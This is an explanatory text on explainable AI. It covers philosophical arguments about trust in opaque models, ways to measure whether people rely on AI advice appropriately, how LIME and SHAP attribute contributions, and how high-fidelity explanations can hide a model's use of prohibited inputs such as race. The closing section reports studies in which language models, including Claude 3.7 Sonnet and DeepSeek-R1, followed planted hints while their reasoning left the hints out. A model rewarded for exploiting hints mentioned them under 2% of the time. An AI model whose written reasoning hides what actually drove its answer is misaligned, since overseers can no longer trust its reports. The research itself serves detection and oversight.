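Explanations can justify trust only if someone can tell good ones from bad ones. Inkeri Koskinen, a philosopher of science, doubts that anyone can do this for opaque models. She argues that science depends on trust between researchers who can take responsibility for their methods. Researchers who use an opaque model to classify data can't say what its classifications are based on, so their colleagues have no rational grounds for trusting them.

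In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) answers that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on a brain scan, her training on thousands of scans and her record of accurate diagnoses, but she can't be sure that nothing else influenced her. If her reasons are good enough, an opaque model with an explanation tool can in principle offer similar ones. The example supports reliabilism at least as much as transparency, since two of her three reasons concern her training and her record.

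Peters also argues that developers can check whether an explanation is accurate. They can hide the inputs it highlights and see whether the model does worse. They can also compare several explanation methods, alter particular inputs, add noise, or repeat the analysis on other data and other models. No single method is foolproof, but agreement between several can give developers good reason to think that the highlighted inputs affected the output. Peters thinks trust also requires developers to make the model accurate, have experts validate it, design it together with scientists and keep monitoring it. He adds that Koskinen's view would let developers disown responsibility for a model by pointing out that it is opaque, even though they chose its training data and tested it.

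Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, is more pessimistic. He compares an explanation to a translation from a language that nobody knows. Someone who doesn't know German can't judge whether a German sentence means "have a nice day", and nobody knows the patterns inside an opaque model well enough to judge an explanation of them. The comparison overlooks tests like those Peters describes. A person who knows no German could follow a translated instruction manual and see whether the machine responds as described. Such a test can expose a bad translation, but it can't show that a translation is complete.

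Robbins also argues that the usefulness of an explanation depends on the kind of output. When people can verify an output independently, he thinks an explanation adds nothing of ethical value. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, for example, a biopsy can show whether it is right. An explanation may still have scientific value, because an unexpected feature could suggest a new hypothesis about skin cancer. Other outputs, such as the best candidate for a job, have no independent check, so people need to evaluate the considerations behind them. Robbins thinks current explanation tools don't make this possible, because they add one opaque process to another. A loan model without race as an input might use a combination of other inputs that nobody recognises as a proxy for race.

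Robbins's conclusion that explanations have no ethical value goes too far. Doctors perform biopsies on moles that the model flags, but they may send home a patient whose cancer it missed, so independent checks don't cover every output. Some proxies are also recognisable in an explanation. An officer who sees "college, −0.6" and knows it is a women's college has a reason to object. Robbins's point is much stronger when a model has hundreds of inputs that interact in complicated ways.

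### Explanations and monitoring

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi start from the account of trust as not monitoring. They argue that explanations foster trust if and only if they help justify the belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief leads people to monitor it less. A physician who stops checking a system because long use has taught them its error patterns can meet this standard. A physician who stops because colleagues praise the system does not, and neither does one who has good reason to believe the system is trustworthy but stops only because the hospital forbids checking.

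Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can justify a user's trust. Performance tests show that a model is reliable, and they don't require explanations. A model that comes with explanations but has been tested on little data deserves no more trust than an opaque one that has succeeded in far more cases, and more varied ones. Developers may use explanations to find and fix faults, but then the improved model's test results, not the explanations, justify trusting it. A physician who studies an explanation to decide whether an output is right is monitoring the system, which on this account is the opposite of trusting it.

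The answer changes when the public is trusting a user and an AI system working together. Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who disagrees with a system about whether a lesion is cancerous. The dermatologist hesitates to overrule the system because it is more accurate on average than doctors with the same experience. An explanation then shows that the parts of the image that mattered most to the system's output are far from the lesion, which gives the dermatologist a good reason to overrule it. If explanations help doctors catch errors in this way, patients have more reason to trust the pair. This explains how the public can trust AI partly because its users don't trust it completely, which seems paradoxical.

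Ferrario and Loi acknowledge that whether explanations make such pairs more reliable is an empirical question. They suggest that explainability can serve as a rough sign of reliability for now, because there is little test data on particular doctors working with particular systems, and patients are unlikely to see it. Explainability is weak evidence of reliability, though, since a misleading explanation could equally persuade a dermatologist to overrule a correct output.

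Monitoring less is justified when checks cost more than the errors they would prevent. Suppose a loan model makes a wrong recommendation in 2% of cases and each error costs the bank $1,000. An officer can check a file for $15, and the check catches every error. Without checks, errors cost an average of $20 per case, so checking saves money. More generally, if an error has probability *p* and costs *L*, and a check costs *c*, checking saves money when $pL > c$. In this example, it stops saving money once the error rate falls to 15/1,000, or 1.5%.

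Suppose an explanation persuades the officer that the error rate is only 1%. Errors would then cost $10 per case on average, less than a check, so the officer stops checking. Whether that is a good idea depends on the true error rate.

| True error rate | Cost per case with checks | Cost per case without checks | Result of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $15 | $10 | Saves $5 |
| 2% | $15 | $20 | Loses $5 |

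The officer may feel equally confident in both rows, and the explanation may read the same. Counting errors would help tell the rows apart. Checking 1,000 files would turn up about 10 errors at the lower rate and about 20 at the higher one.

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't persuade anyone that the model is more reliable. If it speeds up each check and cuts the cost to $8, the break-even error rate falls to 0.8%, so the officer should check every file even if the true error rate is only 1%. In Ferrario and Loi's terms, the officer trusts the model no more than before, but the officer and the model together cost the bank less.

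Explanations could also help the officer decide which files to check. Suppose the 2% average combines an error rate of 11% in a tenth of the cases with 1% in the rest. Checking only the risky tenth costs an average of $1.50 per case, and the remaining errors cost $9, for a total of $10.50 instead of $15. Test results broken down by type of application would save as much, but only if the risky cases belong to a type that the testers examined separately.

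## Measuring whether people rely on a model appropriately

How well a loan officer and a model perform together depends on which recommendations the officer follows. A bank can measure this with old applications whose outcomes it knows. It gives officers the files and the model's recommendations, records what they decide, and compares their decisions with the outcomes.

### Four outcomes and three offices

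Each decision falls into one of four cases.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer follows it | Right decision | Wrong decision (overreliance) |
| Officer overrides it | Wrong decision (underreliance) | Right decision |

Suppose the officers answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an applicant will repay. Anyone who overrides wrong advice then gets the right answer, so accuracy is the share of cases in which officers follow right advice or override wrong advice. (With three or more possible answers, an officer could reject one wrong answer and choose another.) If the model is right in a share $a$ of cases, and officers follow a share $h$ of its right advice and a share $f$ of its wrong advice, then

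$$\text{accuracy} = ah + (1-a)(1-f)$$

Three offices each use the same model on 1,000 cases, and it is right in 800 of them.

| Office | Right advice followed (of 800) | Wrong advice followed (of 200) | Advice followed overall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 100% | 80% |
| B | 720 | 80 | 80% | 84% |
| C | 640 | 160 | 80% | 68% |

Office A accepts everything, so it gets the same score as the model. Office B does better than the model, and Office C would have done better if it had never overridden the model.

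A follow rate equal to the model's accuracy doesn't show that people are relying on the model appropriately. Offices B and C both follow 80% of the advice, and the model is right 80% of the time. But Office C follows 80% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, as it would if its officers chose at random which recommendations to override.

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish overreliance from underreliance. An office that followed all 800 pieces of right advice and 160 of the wrong ones would also score 84%, but all its errors would come from overreliance, whereas half of Office B's come from underreliance. Accuracy can also stay the same when people shift from one kind of error to another. In Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations that were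 right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before deciding that the theme was there. In a bank, a similar shift could mean more bad loans and fewer refusals of good applicants, with the same total number of mistakes.

### Comparing first and final answers

Office B's officers might have reached 84% without looking at the advice, because "following" in the table only means that the final decision matched the recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already agrees with the model.

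Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for one answer before they see the advice and another afterwards. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two measures:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to right advice.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people who start with a right answer keep it against wrong advice.

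Office B's record is compatible with very different values of both.

| | If officers use the advice | If officers ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 740 | 840 |
| First answer wrong, advice right | 200 | 80 |
| Switched to the right advice | 120 | 0 |
| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 0% |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 140 | 120 |
| Kept the right answer | 120 | 120 |
| Relative self-reliance | 86% | 100% |
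| Final accuracy | 84% | 84% |

The two measures have to be read together, because officers who never change their minds get a perfect score on the second. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) similarly points out that users who strongly resist AI avoid misleading advice but also miss useful corrections. Even careful people are unlikely to reach 100% on both measures, because some model errors follow no pattern that anyone could spot.

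Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if people with advice do better than either the people or the model would alone. The officers in the first column meet this standard because they made 840 right decisions with advice, compared with 740 on their own and 800 by the model. The officers in the second column made equally good final decisions, but they don't meet the standard because the model's advice didn't improve their results.

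A simpler measure, the switch fraction, is the share of disagreements in which people change to the model's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports it alongside Schemmer and colleagues' measures. The officers who use the advice switch in 140 of 340 disagreements, or 41%, and this figure includes both 120 good switches and 20 bad ones. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice. An officer who estimates the risk of default at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway, giving the advice a weight of one half.

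Researchers also disagree about what counts as overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies. Ten use the older approach, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which leaves out cases the person would have got wrong without the advice. For the officers who use the advice, the older approach gives an overreliance rate of 80 out of 200, or 40%, and the newer one gives 20 out of 140, or 14%. A reader comparing rates from two studies needs to know which approach each used.

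### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, one of whom they later excluded. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the model's verdict. The others also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it, according to LIME, a common technique for estimating how much each input affects an output. Each participant classified 16 reviews, answering once before seeing the advice and again after. They earned 5.83 euros plus 12 cents for each correct decision. The model was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews so that its advice was right on only eight of the 16.

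| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The researchers conclude that the explanations reduced underreliance without simply making people follow more advice. The evidence is fairly weak. The rise in relative AI reliance only just reaches significance (p = 0.05), and the fall in relative self-reliance could be real even though it was not significant. Neither group met the researchers' own standard for appropriate reliance, because accuracy with advice was not significantly better than accuracy without it.

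People who saw only the verdict switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they barely told the two apart and mostly kept their first answers. The researchers' reading of the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice therefore looks mistaken. With highlighted words, the switching rates were 38.9% and 30.6%, which widened the gap between them from 1.5 points to about 8. That gap is better evidence than either measure alone of whether people can tell right advice from wrong.

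People seem reluctant to switch in other tasks too. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right, and in 20% of cases where it was wrong and they were right. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they missed about two-thirds of the chances to correct a mistake.

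Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate the ability to discriminate from the general tendency to accept advice. If $H$ is the rate of switching to right advice and $F$ the rate of switching to wrong advice, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Discrimination, $d'$, is zero for someone who can't tell right advice from wrong. A positive $c$ means a tendency to reject advice. Rates of 34% and 20% give a $d'$ of about 0.4 and a $c$ of about 0.6. The hotel-review participants who saw only the verdict had a $d'$ of about 0.04.

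### Following at the wrong rate or on the wrong cases

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar separation but measure each problem by the loss it causes. They object to labelling decisions by their outcomes. An officer who accepts a recommendation that has a 95% chance of being right has decided sensibly, but the decision is counted as overreliance in the four-case table if the applicant defaults. The labels can also conflict with the overall result. People who do worse with advice than the model does alone seem to have relied on it too little, yet most of their errors may come from accepting its wrong advice.

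Their framework compares four scores:

1. The baseline, $R_0$, is the better of two simple policies, always following the model or always following the person's own answer.
2. The benchmark, $R$, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information as the person and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right in each case.
3. The constrained benchmark, $R_m$, is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get while following the model only as often as the real people did.
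4. The actual score, $P$, is what the people achieved.

The loss from relying at the wrong rate is $R - R_m$, and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad is $R_m - P$. Guo and colleagues divide each by $R - R_0$, the most that combining the person and the model could add.

To apply this to the three offices, suppose that 800 of the 1,000 files are ordinary and the model is right on 760 of them. The other 200 are unusual in ways the officers can see, and the model is right on only 40. The ideal decision-maker follows the advice on ordinary files and overrides it on unusual ones, for 760 + 160 = 920 right decisions, or 92%. If the officers alone are right less than 80% of the time, the baseline is the model's 80%. (Guo and colleagues count reliance only where the person's own answer differs from the advice. Using all 1,000 cases is a simplification.)

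| Office | Best score at its follow rate | Actual score | Loss from the wrong rate | Loss from poor discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 12 points | 0 points |
| B | 92% | 84% | 0 points | 8 points |
| C | 92% | 68% | 0 points | 24 points |

Combining the officers' judgment with the model's could add at most 12 points. Poor discrimination between good and bad advice lowers Office B's result by two-thirds of that amount and Office C's by twice that amount. Telling either office to trust the model more or less would not address the problem, because their officers need to know which files to doubt. Office A's officers need to start overriding some advice.

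The diagnosis changes if nothing the officers can see distinguishes the model's errors from its successes. The ideal decision-maker would then follow all 1,000 recommendations and score 80%. If it had to override 200, it could only pick them at random, and it would score 68%, the same as Office C. Office C's whole loss would then come from relying at the wrong rate, and the remedy would be to follow every recommendation, even though the model is right only 80% of the time.

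So the result depends on estimating what people could have known, which is hard. When each case is a different text, the data can't show how often the model is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the benchmark by treating every case as unique, which in effect gives the ideal decision-maker hindsight. They calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases. The upper limit can make people look worse at discriminating than they are. They rely mainly on the upper limit, but report that the lower limit supported the same conclusions.

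Researchers have reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the advice slightly too often, but this lowered their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive reviews, the model was so much more accurate than the people that even the ideal decision-maker barely improved on always following it. That experiment therefore had little chance of showing that people working with a model could outperform the model alone.

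### Questionnaires and behaviour

Asking people how much they trust a model is easier than comparing their decisions with known outcomes. But a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular level of accuracy, so it can't show whether trust is calibrated. A bank would learn more by asking officers how many of the next 100 recommendations they expect to be right, because it could compare their answers with the 80 that the model gets right. But an officer who answered "80" might still behave like those in Office C.

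Questionnaires can also mix different ideas of trust. One of the four statements Schemmer and colleagues used was about the AI providing "reliable support", and another was about it keeping "my best interests in mind". On Ryan's view, nobody should agree with the second, however accurate the model is.

Trust ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. In the hotel-review experiment, people who reported more trust were more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. This fits the idea that trust makes people more willing to follow a model without helping them tell when they should. But the explanations changed people's behaviour while barely changing the average rating, so a researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have found no effect.

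*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.43 between people's trust and their agreement with the AI's advice, which would account for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But the correlations it reports within each experimental condition are all negative, so the overall figure is a poor basis for predicting a person's agreement from their trust rating. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found that a general inclination to trust does not predict reliance on AI.

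Behaviour isn't a complete measure of trust either, since officers may follow a model they don't trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ. People may also follow advice without examining it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) therefore combines a trust rating with behavioural measures of whether people agree with the system's verdict and whether they can point out errors in its reasoning. To test whether trust is warranted, researchers still have to vary the model's quality.

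### Designing the test

Asking people for an answer before they see the advice makes Schemmer and colleagues' measures possible, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for one. But it also changes the task, because people who have committed to an answer may think harder about the advice or may stick to what they first said. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that sticking to the first answer could explain the low rate of switching in their own experiment. The third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, on predicting whether offenders would be rearrested, compared people who answered first with people who saw the advice immediately. Those who answered first followed the advice at closer to the best rate but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. If officers normally see the recommendation as soon as they open a file, the bank could also show it immediately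 in the test and estimate their unaided answers from a separate group. The bank would then know how the groups differed on average, but not which officers had changed their minds.

The stakes in a study should resemble those at work. Twenty of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers, and a participant who loses 12 cents for a mistake has less at stake than a loan officer who has to account for a bad loan. Raees and Papangelis report that people overrely less when getting the right answer is worth the effort, so experiments that pay little may exaggerate overreliance. Most studies also cover only isolated decisions, so they could miss an officer who checks carefully in the first week and stops after a year.

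A test needs enough wrong advice, and a good model gives little of it. If a model is right 80% of the time, only about four of its recommendations in 20 cases will be wrong, and an officer may have started with the right answer on only two or three of those. To estimate relative self-reliance to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the bank could need about 100 cases in which an officer starts right and the model is wrong. If such cases come up 140 times in 1,000 files, as they do for the officers who use the advice, the bank would need about 700 files.

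Researchers can save effort by including extra wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but people may follow a model less if they notice that it is often wrong. Researchers also need to adjust the accuracy figure, because the real model is wrong less often. Officers who follow 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, like those in Office B, would score 75% in a test where half the advice was wrong, but 84% with the real model if they behaved the same way.

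All these measures assume that an answer is right or wrong and that the advice arrives at a definite moment. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that conversations with chatbots often meet neither condition. A user may accept one paragraph of a reply and reject another, or adopt the chatbot's framing of a problem many turns before making a decision. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the text users keep, whether they open the sources, and whether they catch errors that researchers have planted. For personal advice, where there may be no correct answer, they propose following up to see whether users achieved what they wanted.

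A test of what an explanation adds needs a group that sees the same advice without the explanation. Comparing officers who get both advice and explanations with officers who get neither would combine the effects of the two. Lai and Tan also included a group that saw the model's prediction with a random heat map, which coloured the words of a review regardless of their influence on the model. If a random map changes decisions as much as a real one, people are not responding to the information in the explanation.

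## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

A bank officer learns nothing from studying a random heat map, and may do worse by studying a wrong explanation than by ignoring it. So someone has to check that explanations accurately describe the model before a bank shows them to its officers.

Developers often use a tool called LIME or one called SHAP to estimate what each input contributed to an opaque model's output. LIME chose the highlighted words in the hotel-review experiment. The two tools define a contribution differently, so anyone checking an explanation has to know what its numbers mean before testing whether they are right.

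### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no access to a model's inner workings. It makes many altered copies of one case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. In symbols, the explanation of case $x$ is

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

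where $f$ is the model, $g$ is a candidate simple model, $z$ is an altered copy, $\pi_x(z)$ is its closeness to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The result is usually a short list of inputs with a weight for each.

Suppose a model considers only whether an applicant has a high income and low debt, and predicts these probabilities of repayment:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
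| High income | 90% | 50% |
| Low income | 30% | 30% |

Low debt helps only applicants with high incomes. Suppose LIME explains the 90% by trying all four combinations of income and debt. If it weights them equally, the best-fitting sum gives 40 points for high income and 20 for low debt. If it halves a combination's weight for each input that differs from the original, the sum gives about 47 and 27. Neither answer is a mistake. No simple sum can reproduce a model in which one input matters only in combination with another, so the answer depends on how much more weight LIME gives to combinations closer to the original.

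One of Ribeiro and colleagues' models sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME's list for one post included "Posting" and "Host", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not show that the model relied on this word, but anyone could confirm it by deleting the word and running the model again.

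The LIME paper also describes two ways the method can fail. If the model's behaviour is strongly non-linear even near the case being explained, no short list of weights will be faithful to it. The list also can't describe features it has no terms for, so if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", highlighting patches of the photograph won't show why. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME picks its altered copies of the case at random, which makes the explanation itself uncertain.

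SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how much each changes the expected output. Since the order matters, SHAP averages over all orders. The contribution of input $i$ is

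$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. If the four types of applicant are equally common, the average output is 50%, and the applicant with a high income and low debt gets these contributions:

| Order | High income | Low debt |
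|---|---|---|
| Income first | +20 (50 to 70) | +20 (70 to 90) |
| Debt first | +30 (60 to 90) | +10 (50 to 60) |
| Average | +25 | +15 |

The contributions add up to 40, the difference between the average of 50 and this applicant's 90. Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values, the numbers this formula gives, meet three conditions: they always add up in this way, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They also show that LIME would produce the same numbers with one particular choice of weights, though not the one it normally uses. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

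SHAP measures each input's contribution relative to an average. The bank's three-input model adds 1.2 points for the refused applicant's income of $30,000, but if the average applicant earns $40,000, SHAP reports −0.4 for the same income. A loan officer would think from the first figure that income had helped the applicant, and from the second that it had hurt. If the average were $30,000, SHAP would report a contribution of zero for income, even though another $5,000 would have got this applicant the loan.

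A value of zero therefore doesn't show that a model ignores an input. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, for flexible models such as ordinary neural networks, someone who has only SHAP's numbers for a case can't be sure of predicting better than chance whether a small change to an input would change the output. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took values near zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect. The theorem concerns the worst case, so the numbers may be more informative about a particular model, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times to find out.

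### Correlated inputs

To calculate an expected output when only some inputs are known, SHAP has to fill in the others. One version, called interventional, draws them from all applicants. The other, called conditional or observational, draws them only from applicants who match on the known inputs. The two versions give the same result if the inputs are independent.

Suppose a bank's model approves every applicant from the east of a city and refuses every applicant from the west. Half the applicants live in each part. Half belong to each of two racial groups, one 90% eastern and the other 90% western. The model has no input for race, but the bank includes race in the analysis. The table shows how credit is divided for approving one eastern applicant from the mostly eastern group. The example is adapted from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023).

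| Version of SHAP | District | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +50 | 0 |
| Conditional, 90% match | +30 | +20 |
| Conditional, 100% match | +25 | +25 |

The interventional version is faithful here, because the model used only the district. The conditional version gives credit to race, which the model never received. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that this can help expose a proxy, such as the district in redlining (refusing loans by neighbourhood). But race would also get credit if the model used only income and income differed between racial groups. The credit means that race is correlated with something the model uses, and someone still has to judge whether the bank should use it.

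Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. For a refused applicant who wants to know what to change, they recommend the interventional version. They tested this on a model of loan defaults by setting each applicant's inputs to the average, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. However, the test favours the interventional version because, for the kind of model they used, interventional values measure exactly how the prediction changes when an input is set to its average.

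The interventional version also has a weakness, because mixing inputs from different people can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The model learned nothing about such people, so its output for them may be arbitrary, but that output still counts towards the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement in which Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, while Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional one for risk management. Many users may not know that they have made a choice, since recent releases of widely used SHAP software use the interventional version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Users' preferences are also a poor guide to which version to use. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026),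 analysts rated a third version clearest, although it draws every unknown input separately and so produces even more impossible cases.

Correlated inputs cause another problem when a bank retrains its model. If income and the ratio of debt to income carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that depends mostly on income, and the next an equally accurate model that depends mostly on the ratio. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no method can rank all such inputs in a way that is both true of each model and the same across training runs. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. An applicant might hear that her income was too low, and a month later, after the bank retrains, an identical applicant might hear that his debts were too high, though each explanation could be true of the model used at the time.

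Caraker and colleagues call a SHAP audit for proxies a coin flip under these conditions, but their own simulations show that the conditions can be narrow. With a correlation of 0.9, two equally important inputs swapped ranks about half the time, but they never did when one had an effect of 1.1 and the other 0.9. The researchers propose averaging the SHAP values over 25 or more trained models and reporting ties. This gives a steadier account of what the data support, but it doesn't describe the one model that refused the applicant.

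### Fidelity without faithfulness

Some explanations take the form of a second, simpler model, such as a page of if-then rules that imitates the first. Developers usually judge these by fidelity, which is how often the simple model gives the same output as the model it explains. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still name the wrong input. The proof takes four steps:

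1. Let $x_1$ be an input the model may use and $x_2$ a prohibited one, and suppose that they are equal in every case. Both are positive for about half of all people and negative for the rest.
2. The model uses only the prohibited input. It returns 1 if $x_2 \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise.
3. The explanation names only the permitted input. It returns 1 if $x_1 \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise.
4. Since $x_1 = x_2$ in every case, the two outputs always agree, and fidelity is 100%.

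Collecting more cases of the same kind would not help, because the two inputs would be equal in those too. To find where the explanation and the model differ, a checker has to change one input while holding the other fixed. With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the explanation returns 1 and the model returns 0. The data contain no such case, so the checker has to invent it. Interventional SHAP invents such cases and would give $x_2$ all the credit, while conditional SHAP would divide the credit equally between the two inputs.

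Real inputs seldom match perfectly, but an explanation can still be misleading when the match is imperfect. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the same sign in 98% of cases, the explanation would have a fidelity of 98% and would still name the wrong input. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a similar second theorem for cases where the permitted inputs are enough to reconstruct the prohibited ones approximately. For example, postcodes often reveal a good deal about race.

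They then tested whether such explanations mislead people. They asked 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students most often chose to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. It was correct about 83% of the time. Each of 41 students then saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

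| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Omitted | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Omitted | Omitted | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | Omitted | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, and the 9.1% is probably one person. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is still too wide to be due to chance. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, so the study gives little evidence that naming the approved facts increased trust further. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the students could not tell from that warning, or from a 98.2% fidelity score, whether this model used race.

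The other six students could question the model through an interactive tool, such as by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six said they would trust the model. This is encouraging, but with only six people, the true share who would trust it could be anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. The tool also helps only people who think to ask about race. People who want to conceal what a model uses can make explanation tools give misleading results, so an outside auditor should be able to query the model itself.

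Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, object more strongly to explanations of this kind. If the second model were completely faithful to the first, they argue, the first would no longer be opaque and would need no explanation. They conclude that the second model must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument works against the claim that a page of rules captures everything a neural network does. It is weaker against a single claim such as "changing this defendant's race would change the prediction", which someone can test without understanding the rest of the model.

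### What language models write about their decisions

Researchers test a model's written reasoning by planting a cue in the input, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the cue. They can't give the reasoning a fidelity score, because it doesn't produce outputs to compare with the model's.

Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Models followed the cues without mentioning them, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The test added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint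 tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. When a model was rewarded in training for exploiting hints, it exploited them more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young's own study covers 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the one suggested, which happened 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not acknowledge hints noticeably more often.

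These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, even for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test. Young suggests that more explicit hints, later changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment could explain the difference. The definition can change the results substantially. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any response containing telltale phrases and sent only the rest to a panel of judges, and it gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint, the first method gave 53.9% and the second 97.3%. If the reasoning mentions the professor, promises to work the problem out independently and then arrives at the professor's answer, it could count as acknowledgment under one method but not the other. Some of the 10,276 answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the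 hint, in which case the reasoning had no influence to acknowledge.

A user who sees only the final answer, such as a loan officer, may miss something in the full reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

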